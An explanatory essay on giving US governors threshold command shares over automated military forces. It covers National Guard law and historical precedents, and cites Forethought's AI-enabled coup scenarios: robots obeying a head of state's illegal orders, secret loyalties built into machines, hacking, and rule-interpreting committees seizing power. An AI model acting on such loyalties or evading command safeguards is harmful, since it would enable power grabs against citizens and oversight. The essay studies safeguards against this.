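# State governors, the National Guard and shared command of automated armed forces

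## Who commands the National Guard, and what a command share would be

The National Guard is a reserve of the United States Army and Air Force that also serves as the military of the states. Most of its members hold civilian jobs and train part-time, typically one weekend a month and two weeks a year. In ordinary times they answer to the governor of their state, who can send them out after a flood or during a riot. The president can also call them into federal service, and they then answer to him, as regular soldiers do.

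This arrangement is the obvious American precedent for the question of whether state governors should hold part of the power to command armed forces if machines one day replace soldiers. The question arises because a ruler who wants to turn an army on its own country needs thousands of people to go along with him, and some of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study by Forethought, a research group that works on the effects of advanced AI, argues that this check could disappear. It says that drones and robots that fully replace soldiers could obey one person or a small group, and that a powerful head of state could push for systems that put his own commands first. A fully automated force, meaning one whose machines carry out orders without soldiers who could refuse them, would have no such check unless somebody built one into its command.

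Governors are natural candidates to share command of an automated force, because voters choose them separately from the president and they already command troops. Supporters would say that no president could turn the force on the public alone if it needed some governors' approval to operate at home. Sceptics might reply that national defence needs quick decisions from one place, and that giving governors a say in every order would fragment it. Other sceptics would accept that the safeguard could work but doubt that it would last, since the federal government could take back the power it had given governors. All three groups can cite the National Guard as evidence, so it matters exactly what governors command today.

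### The three duty statuses

A Guard member's commander depends on the legal status of her duty. Two of the statuses, Title 10 and Title 32, are named after parts of the U.S. Code, the compilation of federal statutes. Another, state active duty, is based on state law.

| Status | Who commands | Who pays | Usual missions | Does the Posse Comitatus Act apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State active duty | The governor | The state | Floods, storms, other local emergencies, civil disorder | No |
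| Title 32 | The governor | The federal government | Required training; disaster response and domestic security; missions that the president or the Secretary of Defense requests | No |
| Title 10 | The president | The federal government | War and other operations abroad; federal missions at home | Yes, unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows an exception |

The National Guard Association of the United States (NGAUS) says the biggest difference between Title 32 and state active duty is who pays. The governor commands in both, but Title 32 is unusual because Washington pays and often chooses the mission. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, traces how this arrangement developed in *The President's Power to Call Out the National Guard* (2024). Congress originally wanted the federal government to pay for the training it requires of the states. Congress added a phrase about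 "other duty" in 1964, authorized drug interdiction in 1989, and in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, let Guard units support missions at the request of the president or the Secretary of Defense.

A governor can turn down a request for Guard troops. In June 2020 the Trump administration asked 15 governors to send troops to Washington, D.C., during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, and four declined.

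The last column of the table shows why a president might prefer to ask. A posse comitatus was the body of citizens whom a sheriff could summon to help him enforce the law. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 sets a fine or up to two years in prison for anyone who willfully uses the federal armed forces as a posse comitatus "or otherwise to execute the laws", unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it (reproduced in Zdatny, 2026, *Notes on Posse Comitatus Act*, on file with the Vermont legislature). Guard members rarely come under the Act because they usually report to a governor, according to the Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained*. A soldier may therefore help make arrests under her governor, but if she does the same under the president, her superiors may face a legal fight. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, concludes that the federal government has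 every incentive to use the Guard in one of its state-led capacities.

The act takes effect mostly without prosecutions. *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters*, a summary by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress, describes the act's most significant effect as the armed forces' own compliance, including service members' long habit of staying out of civilian affairs where they believe the act forbids involvement.

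One state's Guard can be under several commanders on the same day, though each member on duty has only one. Military Times' *'Addicted to the Guard'* (2026) reports that about 3,000 Florida Guard troops, nearly 30% of the total, were overseas in October 2026. Another 800 were on federal orders supporting Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and more were in Washington helping the local police, while the governor had his own uses for the rest.

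ROA (2026), an association of reservists, adds a fourth condition to the usual list, for days when a member performs no military duty. It also warns that the same member's status may differ between legal purposes, such as the protection of her civilian job and the Posse Comitatus Act.

Congress created the federal duty statuses and may soon change them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reserve Component Duty Statuses* (2026) counts 27 provisions of federal law under which reservists can serve, or 29 if one splits a provision that covers three kinds of duty. Bills in both chambers (H.R. 6976 and S. 4801) would merge them into four categories by the purpose of the duty. The bills are broadly modelled on a plan from the RAND Corporation and the Defense Department that keeps the line between Title 10 and Title 32 inside each category. Even so, some members of the House Armed Services Committee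 worried in 2019 that a Defense Department version would weaken governors' control of their Guards, and the Congressional Research Service still lists that loss of control among the possible drawbacks of reform.

### Dual enlistment

The Guard can change commanders because each of its members has joined two organizations. Since 1933, anyone who enlists in a state's Guard has also enlisted in the National Guard of the United States, a federal reserve. This rule fixed a problem described in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990). In 1916, Congress required every guardsman to swear an oath to the nation as well as to his state, and to obey the president as well as the governor. When the president then drafted Guard members for the First World War, the law discharged them from the state militia and did not provide for their return, which nearly destroyed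 the Guard as an organization. Under the 1933 rule, a member who goes on federal active duty is relieved of state duty only until the federal duty ends.

The two memberships are not fully equal. The Court observed that the federal government provides virtually all of the funding, equipment and leadership for the state units, so a governor relies on federal money and equipment even when she commands her Guard under Title 32. A state can lose that support if it fails to meet federal requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Control of the National Guard Not in Federal Service*.

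### The routes into federal service

Federalization is the move from state command into Title 10 status. The main routes are these:

- 10 U.S.C. 12406: the president may call up Guard members of any state against a foreign invasion or the danger of one, against a rebellion or the danger of one, or when he cannot execute federal law with the regular forces.
- 10 U.S.C. 251 (Insurrection Act): a state's legislature, or its governor if the legislature cannot convene, may ask the president for help against an insurrection, and he may then call up the militia of other states.
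- 10 U.S.C. 252 (Insurrection Act): the president may act without a request when he considers that obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts.
- 10 U.S.C. 253 (Insurrection Act): the president is to act, again without a request, against violence or conspiracy that deprives people of constitutional rights which the state fails to protect, or that obstructs federal law.
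- 10 U.S.C. 12301(a): in a war or national emergency that Congress has declared, the armed services may order reserve units to active duty until six months after it ends.
- 10 U.S.C. 12301(b) and (d): at any time, they may order units to active duty for up to 15 days a year, or individual volunteers for longer, but for Guard members they need the governor's consent.
- 10 U.S.C. 12302: in a national emergency that the president has declared, they may order up to a million reservists to duty for up to 24 months.

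The list contains two kinds of power. Under section 12406 and the Insurrection Act, the president can call on the militia of the states for purposes close to those the Constitution names: executing the laws, suppressing insurrection and repelling invasion. Under sections 12301 and 12302, which are among the general rules for reservists in the U.S. Code's *Armed Forces* title, the federal government can order out people who are already its reservists. Dual enlistment makes this second kind of call possible.

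Governors appear in the list less often than one might expect. The U.S. Code's *Insurrection* (2021) chapter gives them a part only in section 251, which lets them request troops when the legislature cannot meet. Section 12406, in the chapter of the U.S. Code's *National Guard Members in Federal Service* (2024), requires orders to go out "through the governors", but this need not give governors a right to stop them. The wording did not keep President Trump from federalizing 4,000 California Guard members over their governor's objection in 2025. A federal appeals court held that the call-up exceeded his authority only in October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026). Only section 12301 makes an order unlawful without the governor's consent, in subsections (b) and (d) and in a minor provision on medical care.

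### Shares, thresholds and blocking coalitions

A command share is one official's part of the power to authorize military orders, and it has no effect without other officials' shares. Under a k-of-n threshold rule, n officials hold one share each, and an order takes effect once any k of them approve it. Cryptography can enforce this rule with a digital key that works only when at least k officials contribute their pieces.

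Suppose the holders are the president, the governor of Ohio and the governor of Oregon, and the rule is 2-of-3. An order takes effect if any two of them approve it, so the two governors can act without the president. No holder can send the force out or hold it back alone. The smallest group whose refusal stops an order is the blocking coalition. With n holders and k required approvals, its size is n − k + 1, which here is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. If b holders refuse, n − b are left, and the order fails once n − b falls below k. The smallest b for which that happens is n − k + 1.

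The number of approvals an order needs and the number of refusals that stop it therefore always add up to n + 1, where n is the number of holders. With three holders, a 3-of-3 rule gives each of them a veto, and a 1-of-3 rule lets each of them give orders alone. If the president and all fifty governors held shares under a 26-of-51 rule, an operation would need 26 approvals to go ahead, and 26 refusals would stop it. For a fixed group of holders, each extra approval required reduces the number of refusals needed to block an order by one.

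A plain threshold rule also treats all holders alike. In the example, the governors of Ohio and Oregon could send the force into action over the president's objection, which is hard to reconcile with a Constitution that makes him commander in chief. A designer could avoid this by requiring approval from the president and at least one governor for every order. The president could then block any order alone, but a governor could block one only if the other governor also refused. This is no longer a simple 2-of-3 rule, although every order still needs two of the same three people.

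Nobody appears to have published a proposal to give governors shares of this kind, though a thorough search might find one. The idea extends wider proposals for dividing command over military AI among several people or institutions. Recent bills in Congress aim instead to keep a person in charge of the machine. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would require designated human decision-makers, with documented authority and a practical ability to override or shut down the system, for autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance and other high-consequence uses. As described there, the bill would not require the agreement of a second person outside the chain of command. On nuclear weapons, the *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office says the decision to launch should stay "solely with the Commander in Chief".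 Such rules address the worry that machines will make the decision, but not the worry about what one person might order the machines to do.

### Alternating command and joint command

Governors and the president share the National Guard through alternating command, in which an order to a Guard unit needs only one commander's approval at any given time. In Perpich, a dispute over whether a governor could keep his Guard members from training abroad, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that each member keeps three hats in the closet, a civilian one, a state militia one and an army one, and wears only one at a time. Under joint command with a threshold rule, each order would need several approvals when it is issued, so no holder of a command share could ever command the force alone.

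In September 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used his state's Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock. President Eisenhower then issued an executive order authorizing the Secretary of Defense to take Guard units in Arkansas into federal service to enforce the federal court's orders on enrolment. Guard members who had been under the governor's command came under the president's. Neither man needed the other's agreement. Under a 2-of-2 rule, Faubus would have needed Eisenhower's agreement to use the Guard to bar the students, and Eisenhower would have needed Faubus's agreement to use it to protect them.

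The Guard's history is therefore direct evidence of how governors and presidents behave when each can command the whole force in turn. It offers much less evidence about joint command, and most of that comes from section 12301, which requires a governor's consent before certain federal orders take effect. This is a 2-of-2 rule, as described in the last section, because either the federal government or the governor can stop the order by refusing.

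The resemblance is limited. The governor consents only to the transfer of soldiers into federal service. After that, the president alone commands them, and the governor has no vote on whether they guard a depot or clear a street. Consent is required for short tours and for volunteers, but not under the provisions for wars and national emergencies. It comes from the governor of the soldiers' home state, whereas the person with most reason to object to a domestic operation is the host governor, whose state the force will operate in. Congress has also barred governors from refusing consent to duty abroad because of the mission's location, purpose, type or schedule, a limit that the Supreme Court upheld in Perpich.

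A governor's right to decline a Title 32 request is in some ways stronger than the right to consent under section 12301, because she can change her mind during the mission, which section 12301 does not obviously allow. *Newly elected Democratic governors could bring troops home* (Dempsey and Jaime, 2026) reported that six states with Guard troops in Washington had just elected Democratic governors, who could recall the 662 troops concerned, though the administration had options for continuing the deployment. A governor who recalls troops does so as their sole commander, however. The four governors who refused in 2020 did not stop the operation, because eleven others took part. Under a threshold rule, the number of refusals would have decided whether any troops went.

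The Sherrill Amendment, the proposal closest to joint consent, concerns these loans. Protect Democracy's *Domestic Military Deployment Reforms*, a list of changes that the non-partisan advocacy group supports, includes it. Under the amendment, the chief executives of both the sending and the receiving state would have to approve any deployment across state lines at the president's request under Title 32. Counting the president, three officials would have to agree, and any one of them could prevent the deployment (a 3-of-3 rule). The host governor would have a formal role in the decision for the first time. The amendment would not cover Title 10 deployments, so a president whose request was refused could still try to use the Insurrection Act. It would also apply only to the sending of troops, and the sending governor would still give their daily orders.

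### A veto over a common force, or a force of one's own

Giving governors a role like the one they have with the Guard could mean two things. Governors could have a veto over some orders to a single national army of machines. Or each governor could command a separate force of machines belonging to the state.

Federal law already lets a state maintain, at its own expense, a defence force separate from its National Guard, and the federal government may not call, order or draft that force into the armed forces. Florida has one, the volunteer Florida State Guard, for hurricanes and other state needs. In a footnote to Perpich, however, the justices said that the president might still be able to call up state defence forces as militia under the statutes that now form the Insurrection Act, and left the question open.

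A governor with a veto can stop a national operation but cannot start one. If she had her own machines, she could start an operation in her state, but could stop a federal one only by putting her machines in its way. The framers of the Constitution were wary of that outcome. Without the consent of Congress, no state may keep troops in peacetime, or go to war unless an enemy invades or is about to. The Brennan Center warns that if one state could send its Guard troops into another without permission, any quarrel between states could end in a physical confrontation between their forces. A command share carries no such risk, because it gives a governor no forces to send.

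## The case that governors' shares would block domestic misuse

Forethought argues that mature democracies rarely see even an attempted coup because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. An officer who might join a plot will probably stay out if he thinks the next unit will refuse. Supporters of governors' shares want to create a similar obstacle in a force without soldiers by making its machines wait for approval from people the president does not control.

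### How machines could come to obey one person

Engineers could train a fully automated force to follow the law and refuse illegal orders. Forethought recommends this but gives reasons to doubt that it would be enough. A president is commander in chief, so he can ask for machines that obey him without arousing suspicion. People may not trust a machine to judge whether an order is legal, particularly when officials disagree about the law. A war, or the threat of one, would leave little time for testing.

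In one of Forethought's scenarios, military officials buy robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. They train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never decide which takes priority. The robots then obey some of his illegal orders, including ones that could help him stage a coup.

A president would not need to control the whole army to seize power. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep the others from intervening. A rule giving governors a share of command would therefore have to cover nearly every armed machine, because a president might need only the few it left out.

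Forethought proposes that no single person should control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup, and describes two ways to arrange this. In the first, the military keeps its chain of command, and lower-ranking officers each control a small group of weapons. A general could then use a large group only through those officers, who might refuse. In the second, a large group of weapons can act together, but its orders take effect only after several people approve them. Larger changes to the weapons' objectives could require more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. Governors' shares are a version of the second arrangement, although Forethought has high-ranking officials in mind as the approvers.

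More tentatively, Forethought suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens. The weapons could operate abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems, but only a human army would deal with a human insurrection. A ban is simpler than a share, and no president could talk a governor into waiving it. But it requires keeping a human army. A country that had replaced all its soldiers would have no force to send against an armed uprising, and its government would be tempted to drop the ban as soon as a serious uprising began. A governors' share would allow domestic use, but only if someone outside the federal government agreed.

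Forethought has "significant uncertainty" about which rules would work best. It expects dangerous edge cases in both "obey the law" and "no domestic use", and accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to power. It also worries that if AI systems deferred completely to a committee that interpreted their rules, the committee could stage a coup itself. Governors would pose a similar danger under a plain threshold rule, so supporters do best to defend a threshold rule that also requires the president's approval for every order.

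Even a good share rule would address only one of the routes to a military coup that Forethought describes, the one where the machines openly answer to one person. Somebody could also build a secret loyalty into the machines, quietly manufacture a new force, or hack the machines and use them without a governor's approval.

### Why governors

Requiring several approvals achieves little if the president chooses who gives them. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy refused and left, and the next official in line carried out the order. A president could treat a panel of generals and cabinet secretaries the same way. If an order needed three approvals out of five and all five members refused, he would have to replace three of them.

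A president cannot replace a governor, because each state's voters choose their own, often in a different year from the presidential election. He can still put pressure on governors, for example by threatening their states' federal money, and those of his own party may side with him out of loyalty. But a governor who refuses him keeps her office and her share of command.

Governors, like members of Congress and federal judges, do not serve at the president's pleasure, but governors are also responsible for the place where the machines would operate. They run the state police and emergency services, so they can tell whether a city has actually lost control of its streets. At the next election, they face the people whom the machines might have harmed. A senator from Ohio also answers to Ohioans, but she has no police force to consult and shares the blame for a federal decision with 99 colleagues.

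If a domestic operation needed the approval of the president and any 26 of the 50 governors, 25 refusals would stop it, because only 25 governors would be left to approve it. A president who tried to get approval through threats or bribes would have to win over enough governors to reach 26, and any governor he approached could tell the press.

Under this rule, 26 governors could approve an operation in a state whose own governor objects. Requiring the host governor's approval would prevent that, but it would also let one governor block a justified operation, as Governor Faubus surely would have done in Little Rock. And Washington, D.C., where a coup would probably begin, has no governor. A designer could combine the two rules by requiring the host governor's approval for operations in a state and the approval of some number of governors for operations in the capital.

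### Hamilton and Madison on the states as a check

The argument for using state governments in this way is as old as the Constitution. Hamilton made it in *Federalist No. 28*, one of the newspaper essays that defended the proposed Constitution in 1787 and 1788. He argued that if rulers betray the people in a country with only one government, its districts have no authorities of their own to organise resistance. Citizens can only "rush tumultuously to arms", and the rulers can often crush them before they get started. In a federation, the people can use either of their two governments against the other.

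Hamilton thought the state legislatures would see trouble coming, since they had better information than ordinary citizens. They could agree on a plan, write to each other and combine their forces. The size of the country would also help, because if a federal army put down resistance in one state, distant states could raise fresh forces, and the army would have to abandon what it had won to fight them. He concluded that the state governments would provide "complete security" against an attack on public liberty by the national government.

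Giving governors a share of command would improve on the early warning that Hamilton counted on. A president who needs 26 governors has to tell at least 26 governors what he wants to do before he does it. Shares would also make resistance much easier to organise. In Hamilton's account, the states had to notice the danger, agree on a response and raise troops while a federal army was on the move. Governors with shares would only have to do nothing, and the president would have to build a coalition.

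In *Federalist No. 46*, Madison described how resistance to the federal government might grow. If a federal measure was unpopular in one state, people there might refuse to co-operate with federal officers, the governor would show disapproval (the "frowns of the executive magistracy"), and the state legislature would create obstacles. Several neighbouring states acting together could create difficulties that the federal government would hardly want to face. An attack on the authority of the states in general would alarm all of them, and they would plan their resistance together.

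Madison then supposed the worst, a federal army as large as the country could support and entirely loyal to the federal government. By the best estimate he knew, no country could keep more than a hundredth of its population under arms, or one in 25 of those able to fight. That limited the United States to an army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 men. A militia of nearly half a million armed citizens would oppose it, led by officers from among themselves and by state governments they trusted. The militia would have outnumbered the army by about 17 to 1 or 20 to 1, depending on the army's size.

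Madison's argument relied on organisation as well as numbers and weapons. He wrote that European governments were afraid to let their people have arms. He thought arms alone might be enough for Europeans to overthrow their rulers, and was certain they would succeed if they also had local governments they had chosen and officers appointed by those governments. Under a share rule, governors would provide that kind of organisation, but not the half-million men in Madison's argument.

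### The Domestic Violence Clause

The Constitution already makes one kind of federal help depend on a state's request. Under the Domestic Violence Clause (Article IV, section 4), the United States must protect each state against "domestic Violence", meaning riot or insurrection within the state, when the legislature asks for help. The governor may ask only if the legislature cannot meet, as in section 251 of the Insurrection Act.

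Judge Jay Bybee read the Domestic Violence Clause broadly in a December 2025 statement accompanying the Ninth Circuit's order in *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025), a dispute over sending the Guard to Portland. He argues that the clause limits Congress's power under the Militia Clause to provide for calling out the militia. In his view, the president may not deploy the militia against unrest in a state without the state's consent, even if the unrest obstructs federal law.

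Bybee's evidence begins with the Constitutional Convention, where delegates voted eight to three against deleting the condition that a state must first ask for federal help. Luther Martin told them that the state's consent "ought to precede the introduction of any extraneous force whatever". Bybee then goes through two centuries of practice. During the railway strike of 1877, local officials in Toledo begged a federal commander for help, but he refused because the governor of Ohio had not asked for it. When miners went on strike in Goldfield, Nevada, Theodore Roosevelt sent troops at the governor's request but told them not to act until the legislature had confirmed the request.

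Goldfield is probably the closest this history comes to a working host-state share. The troops were in place and their commander in chief was willing, but they still waited for the state legislature to agree. President Tyler also distinguished the legislature from the governor during the Dorr Rebellion of 1841–1842, when he told the governor of Rhode Island that only the legislature could ask for troops while it was able to meet. The clause is therefore a precedent for giving the state a say, with the governor acting only when the legislature cannot meet. For machines that might act within minutes, the governor may be the only practical holder of the share, though the legislature could instruct her in advance on how to use it.

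Bybee accepts one large exception. If a state itself violates rights under the Fourteenth Amendment, or tolerates their violation, the president can send troops without its consent. The exception covers Little Rock, and any sensible share rule would need a similar one, because otherwise a governor could use her veto to continue the abuse. Somebody would have to decide when the exception applied. A court is the obvious choice, but it might take days to rule, and a president with a friendly judge could use the exception to get around the governors.

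Bybee's statement is not a ruling, and he took no position on who should win the case. Judge Tung rejects Bybee's theory in a reply published with the same Ninth Circuit order. He argues that violence is no longer merely "domestic" once it obstructs federal law, and that the president can then act without asking anyone. President Cleveland did so in 1894, sending troops to Chicago during the Pullman strike over the Illinois governor's objection. Tung considers this normal, though Bybee calls it a departure from practice.

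Tung's argument about the early history is stronger than Bybee's. In 1794, when settlers in Georgia set up their own republic on Creek land, Secretary of State Edmund Randolph advised President Washington that the federal government could not intervene in violence within a state unless the state asked it to. Bybee relies on that advice, but Tung points out that Randolph also thought, in the same letter, that the president could call out the militia of Georgia or any other state if the settlers were also acting against the United States. During the Whiskey Rebellion that same year, Pennsylvania's governor opposed using the militia but left the decision to Washington. Early presidents clearly preferred to have a state's agreement, but it is much less clear that they thought they needed it to enforce federal law.

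Tung does accept that the federal government appears to need an application from the state before it acts against disorder that breaks only state law. Giving the host state a share in such operations would make the machines enforce a rule that both judges recognise. But a president can usually find a federal law that somebody is obstructing. George Mason warned of this danger in 1788, saying that a meeting of three or four people might be called an insurrection so that the militia could disperse them. A share that covered only state-law disorder would therefore be easy to evade. One that covered every domestic use of the force would be much stronger, but it would go beyond what Tung thinks the Constitution requires.

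Nor would Bybee let a governor's refusal settle the matter in court. He proposes a test in steps:

1. The president states which legal ground he is relying on and what facts support it, and the court starts by deferring to him.
2. The state can then show that the ground does not exist, for example because the police and the courts were able to enforce the law.
3. If it succeeds, the president has to produce evidence.
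4. If he does, the state has a last chance to prove that his reason was a pretext.

In court, the state bears the burden of persuasion throughout, and the hearing might come after the troops had arrived. A governor with a share of command could keep the machines from moving.

Congress could give governors more than this. Under the Militia Act of 1792, a Supreme Court justice or a federal district judge had to certify that an obstruction of federal law was too powerful for the courts before the president could call out the militia against it. Washington obtained this certification before acting in the Whiskey Rebellion, and Congress dropped the requirement in 1795. Judge Tung, who finds no right of state consent in the Constitution, uses the repeal to show that the decision now belongs to the president alone. But he also writes that Congress could restore the requirement at any time, and that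 it could have made the president obtain a state's consent. He thus leaves room for Congress to create such a right. He was writing about the militia, though, and a single national force of machines would look more like the regular army, which the president commands at all times.

### A veto without a militia

The analogy with the founders is weakest on enforcement, because Madison's states could have fought. A federal government that ignored the governors' objections would have faced half a million armed men. A governor who withholds her share has only the lock in the machines to enforce her refusal, and it protects her state only while the machines respond to it.

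Madison also opposed a state veto over the militia. Several proposals at the ratifying conventions would have required a state's consent before its militia left the state or served beyond a fixed time. According to Tung, Madison told the Virginia convention that such a requirement would "destroy the general government". He feared that in a war each state would expect to be attacked next and would keep its militia at home, leaving the others to fall one by one. This objection has less force against a governor who only declines to have automated forces used on her own people. But Tung adds that the ratifiers wanted the government to be able to act quickly against rebellion and obstruction of federal law, and a host governor's veto could delay that.

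Madison's calculation depends on soldiers coming from the population, which limits the size of an army. Hamilton made a similar assumption when he wrote that as the country became able to afford a larger army, its population and natural strength would grow as well. Machines come from factories, so a government with enough money and industry could, without recruiting any citizens, build a force that no militia could resist.

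Supporters can answer that this last difference makes their case stronger. If Madison's militia could no longer defeat a federal army, the check he relied on has gone, and the federal government's opponents need some way to stop the machines before they are sent. In Madison's account, the people's refusal to work with federal officers and the governor's disapproval came before any fighting, and he thought it would be madness for the federal government to push matters as far as a war. A share makes that early refusal effective without the need to win a battle afterwards.

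Supporters of governors' shares can also draw on Tung. He denies that governors have a veto, but he is not worried about presidential abuse, partly because the militia consists of ordinary citizens under officers whom the states appoint. He quotes Hamilton's remark that there could be no danger from men "who are daily mingling with the rest of their countrymen". Robots would have no such ties to other citizens. The Constitution reserves the appointment of militia officers to the states, but a fully automated force would have no officers in the field for them to appoint. A command share would restore some of the influence that the states would lose.

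The harder objection is that a president who controls the machines could have the lock removed. Supporters can accept this and still argue that the lock would deter many attempts. Forethought suggests that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would try it only if they had an easy chance. A president who first had to strip fifty governors of their shares would not have one. The governors would have good reason to defend their power, and he would need engineers to change the machines, some of whom might refuse or warn the public. That protection would be much weaker if AI systems had replaced the engineers as well as the soldiers.

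## The case that governors' shares would fragment defence

A lock that makes the president wait for governors' approval would delay him in answering an attack as well as in attempting a coup. Critics of governors' shares think that a country in danger needs one commander, and that governors would put their own states first, as several did during the War of 1812.

### Hamilton on defence by the states

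Hamilton, whom supporters of governors' shares can quote on the states as a check, also made a classic argument against leaving defence to them. In *The Federalist 25*, published in December 1787, he replied to the idea that the states could provide for the common defence under the Union's direction. British, Spanish and Indian territory surrounded the country from Maine to Georgia, so all the states were in danger, and he thought they should meet it from a common treasury. Otherwise an exposed state such as New York would have to pay for its own defence and, in effect, its neighbours'. It might spend too little, and then everyone's safety would depend on one state's "parsimony, improvidence or inability". Or it might grow rich and build a large army, and the other states would take fright and arm themselves. The country would end up with several armies, larger than it needed, which the states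 might turn against the national government.

Hamilton also thought state control of armies would be bad for liberty. He argued that people tend to side with their state government against the federal one, so they watch it less closely. Since an army is dangerous in anyone's hands, he preferred to leave it with the government that people suspect. On his view, governors' closeness to voters, which supporters of shares value, might help a governor get away with misusing automated forces.

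Most of this applies to separate state armies, which a command share would not create. Critics find stronger support in *Federalist No. 74*, where Hamilton wrote that directing a war, more than any other task of government, requires a single hand. American military doctrine calls this principle unity of command, meaning that all forces working towards one purpose should answer to one commander with authority to direct them. Where that is impossible, as it often is in an alliance, the doctrine is instead to seek unity of effort, in which separate commanders coordinate towards a shared goal.

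Suppose hostile drones are approaching Norfolk, Virginia, and an order to intercept them needs the approval of 26 governors. Even if every governor wants to help, some may be asleep, and the drones may arrive before 26 have answered. Supporters of governors' shares could reply that governors should have to approve only orders to use the automated force against people in the United States. Critics would then have to show that this narrower rule would also weaken national defence.

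Hamilton made another argument in *The Federalist 25* that applies to any rule of this kind. He thought that governments break rules that get in their way during an emergency, and that each breach makes the next one easier. Pennsylvania's bill of rights opposed standing armies in peacetime, yet the state was raising troops to deal with disorder in one or two counties. Massachusetts had raised troops against a rebellion without waiting for Congress to consent, although the law then required it. Hamilton thought this showed "how unequal parchment provisions are to a struggle with public necessity".

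A cryptographic lock is harder to break than a legal clause. The federal government would know this in advance and would have good reason to ask its engineers for an override, which a president who wanted to misuse the force could then use too.

### The governors who refused in 1812

When Congress declared war on Britain in June 1812, efforts to enlarge the regular army had produced fewer than 12,000 men, according to Heidler and Heidler in *America's citizen soldiers*. President Madison now needed the militia, which he had once counted on to resist a federal army, to fight the British.

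On 22 June 1812 Major General Henry Dearborn, the US commander in the north-east, asked Governor Caleb Strong of Massachusetts for 41 companies of militia. Eight were for Rhode Island, and 33 would guard harbours in Massachusetts, which then included Maine. Strong, who opposed the war, refused. He explained his refusal to the legislature that October in a speech printed in the *Resolves of the General Court of Massachusetts*.

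The Constitution lets Congress provide for calling out the militia to execute federal law, suppress insurrections and repel invasions. Strong pointed out that neither Dearborn nor the Secretary of War had claimed in June that Massachusetts was invaded or about to be. He argued that if a declaration of war was enough to justify the call, Congress and the president could call out the whole militia whenever they liked and keep it for as long as the war lasted. He also doubted that the danger was real, because the army was moving regular troops away from the coast to Albany. When the Secretary wrote in July that the danger of invasion had increased since the president's order, Strong observed that the president had given the order before the war began.

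Strong then put two questions to the state's highest court, and three justices replied that the governor, as commander of the militia, had the right to decide whether one of the three emergencies existed. They reasoned that the Constitution had not given that decision to Congress or the president, so the states kept it, and that if the president could decide, every state's militia would be at his command. They saw no practical difficulty, because such emergencies would be easy to recognise and the public interest would lead governors to obey promptly.

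Strong also asked who could command the militia once it was in federal service. The justices answered that only militia officers or the president in person could. They did not settle what would happen if militia and regular troops served together in the president's absence, but suggested the two might act "in concert as allied forces".

The governors of Connecticut and Rhode Island raised the same two objections, which James Monroe, then Secretary of War, describes in a letter attached to the U.S. Senate's *Report of the Committee on Military Affairs* (1815). In 1813 Vermont's governor, Martin Chittenden, issued a proclamation recalling a brigade that had gone to defend a neighbouring state. Officers of the brigade refused to obey him, whereas machines would have followed whichever commander their software recognised.

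The governors were still willing to defend New England. They wanted their soldiers close to home in case of British raids, according to the White House Historical Association's *New England Convention*. In August 1812, when people in two towns on Maine's eastern border said they feared an attack by lawless neighbours, Strong put three companies into federal service to protect them. He was willing to send troops when he was convinced of the danger, but critics of governors' shares object to making defence depend on a governor's judgement.

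### What the refusals cost

Heidler and Heidler think the refusals contributed to the poor American showing in the north-east, because New England had the most effective and best-equipped militia in the country. They also describe problems that had nothing to do with governors. The army made scattered attacks on Canada when it should have concentrated on Montreal, and at Queenston Heights many militiamen who had turned out for the war refused to cross the river into Canada. The National Park Service's *Driven by distraction* adds that one general surrendered Detroit without firing a shot and that a quarrel between two others doomed the 1813 assault on Montreal. New England's militia would have enlarged the army but not changed who commanded it.

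The clearest test came in Maine. According to Fraser's *The Battle of Hampden and Its Aftermath*, the British wanted to annex eastern Maine to Canada to protect the route between Halifax and Quebec. They landed in September 1814 with nearly 6,000 troops, by Bratten's count in *Great Consternation and Alarm* (2014), and took Castine on the first day. Dearborn's 1812 request had included three companies for Castine, but these could hardly have stopped such a force, and their six months of service would have ended long before the landing.

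Strong's decisions in 1814 are harder to defend, because an enemy army on American soil was the emergency that the justices had said would be easy to recognise. Portland's leaders asked him for help, and on 11 September they learned that he had refused. He also refused the War Department's request for troops to help Portland and drive the British out of Maine. The British held more than a hundred miles of coast, and stayed until the peace treaty.

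The dispute about who could command the militia also did damage. At Portland some militia officers refused to serve under regular officers and nearly caused a revolt. The army ended the dispute by putting all the militia units under a single militia general, Alford Richardson, but he then spent most of his time arguing with his own officers. Still, between two and three thousand militiamen gathered in the town, and the British decided that attacking it was not worth it. The militia that ran away at Hampden a few days earlier had a single commander, but his officers spent the evening before the battle quarrelling about what to do.

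Under Strong's doctrine, each governor decided only about his own state's militia, so three refusals kept three states' troops out of the war. A threshold rule makes it harder for a few governors to weaken national defence, but it lets a larger group block a call-up everywhere. The Union had 18 states in 1812. If a call-up had needed the president and any ten governors, three refusals would have had no effect, but nine (18 − 10 + 1) would have kept every state's militia at home, even where the governor wanted to fight.

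### Who decides that there is an emergency

Monroe replied to the governors in February 1815 that Congress's power over the militia was unconditional. If it depended on governors' consent, he wrote, a governor could block it by denying that an emergency existed. He also argued that the president did not have to command the militia in person, since no president had ever done so. The Senate committee agreed. Peace had removed the need for a law, but the committee feared that the states would repeat their claims in a future war and bring "discordant and contradictory councils" into decisions about defence.

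Monroe also warned that if the states could withhold the militia, the federal government would have to rely on standing armies for all national purposes. Similarly, if governors could hold back an automated force that the president thought he needed, he would have a reason to ask Congress for another that they could not hold back. Supporters of shares would need a rule broad enough to cover the new force and convenient enough that Congress had no good reason to buy it.

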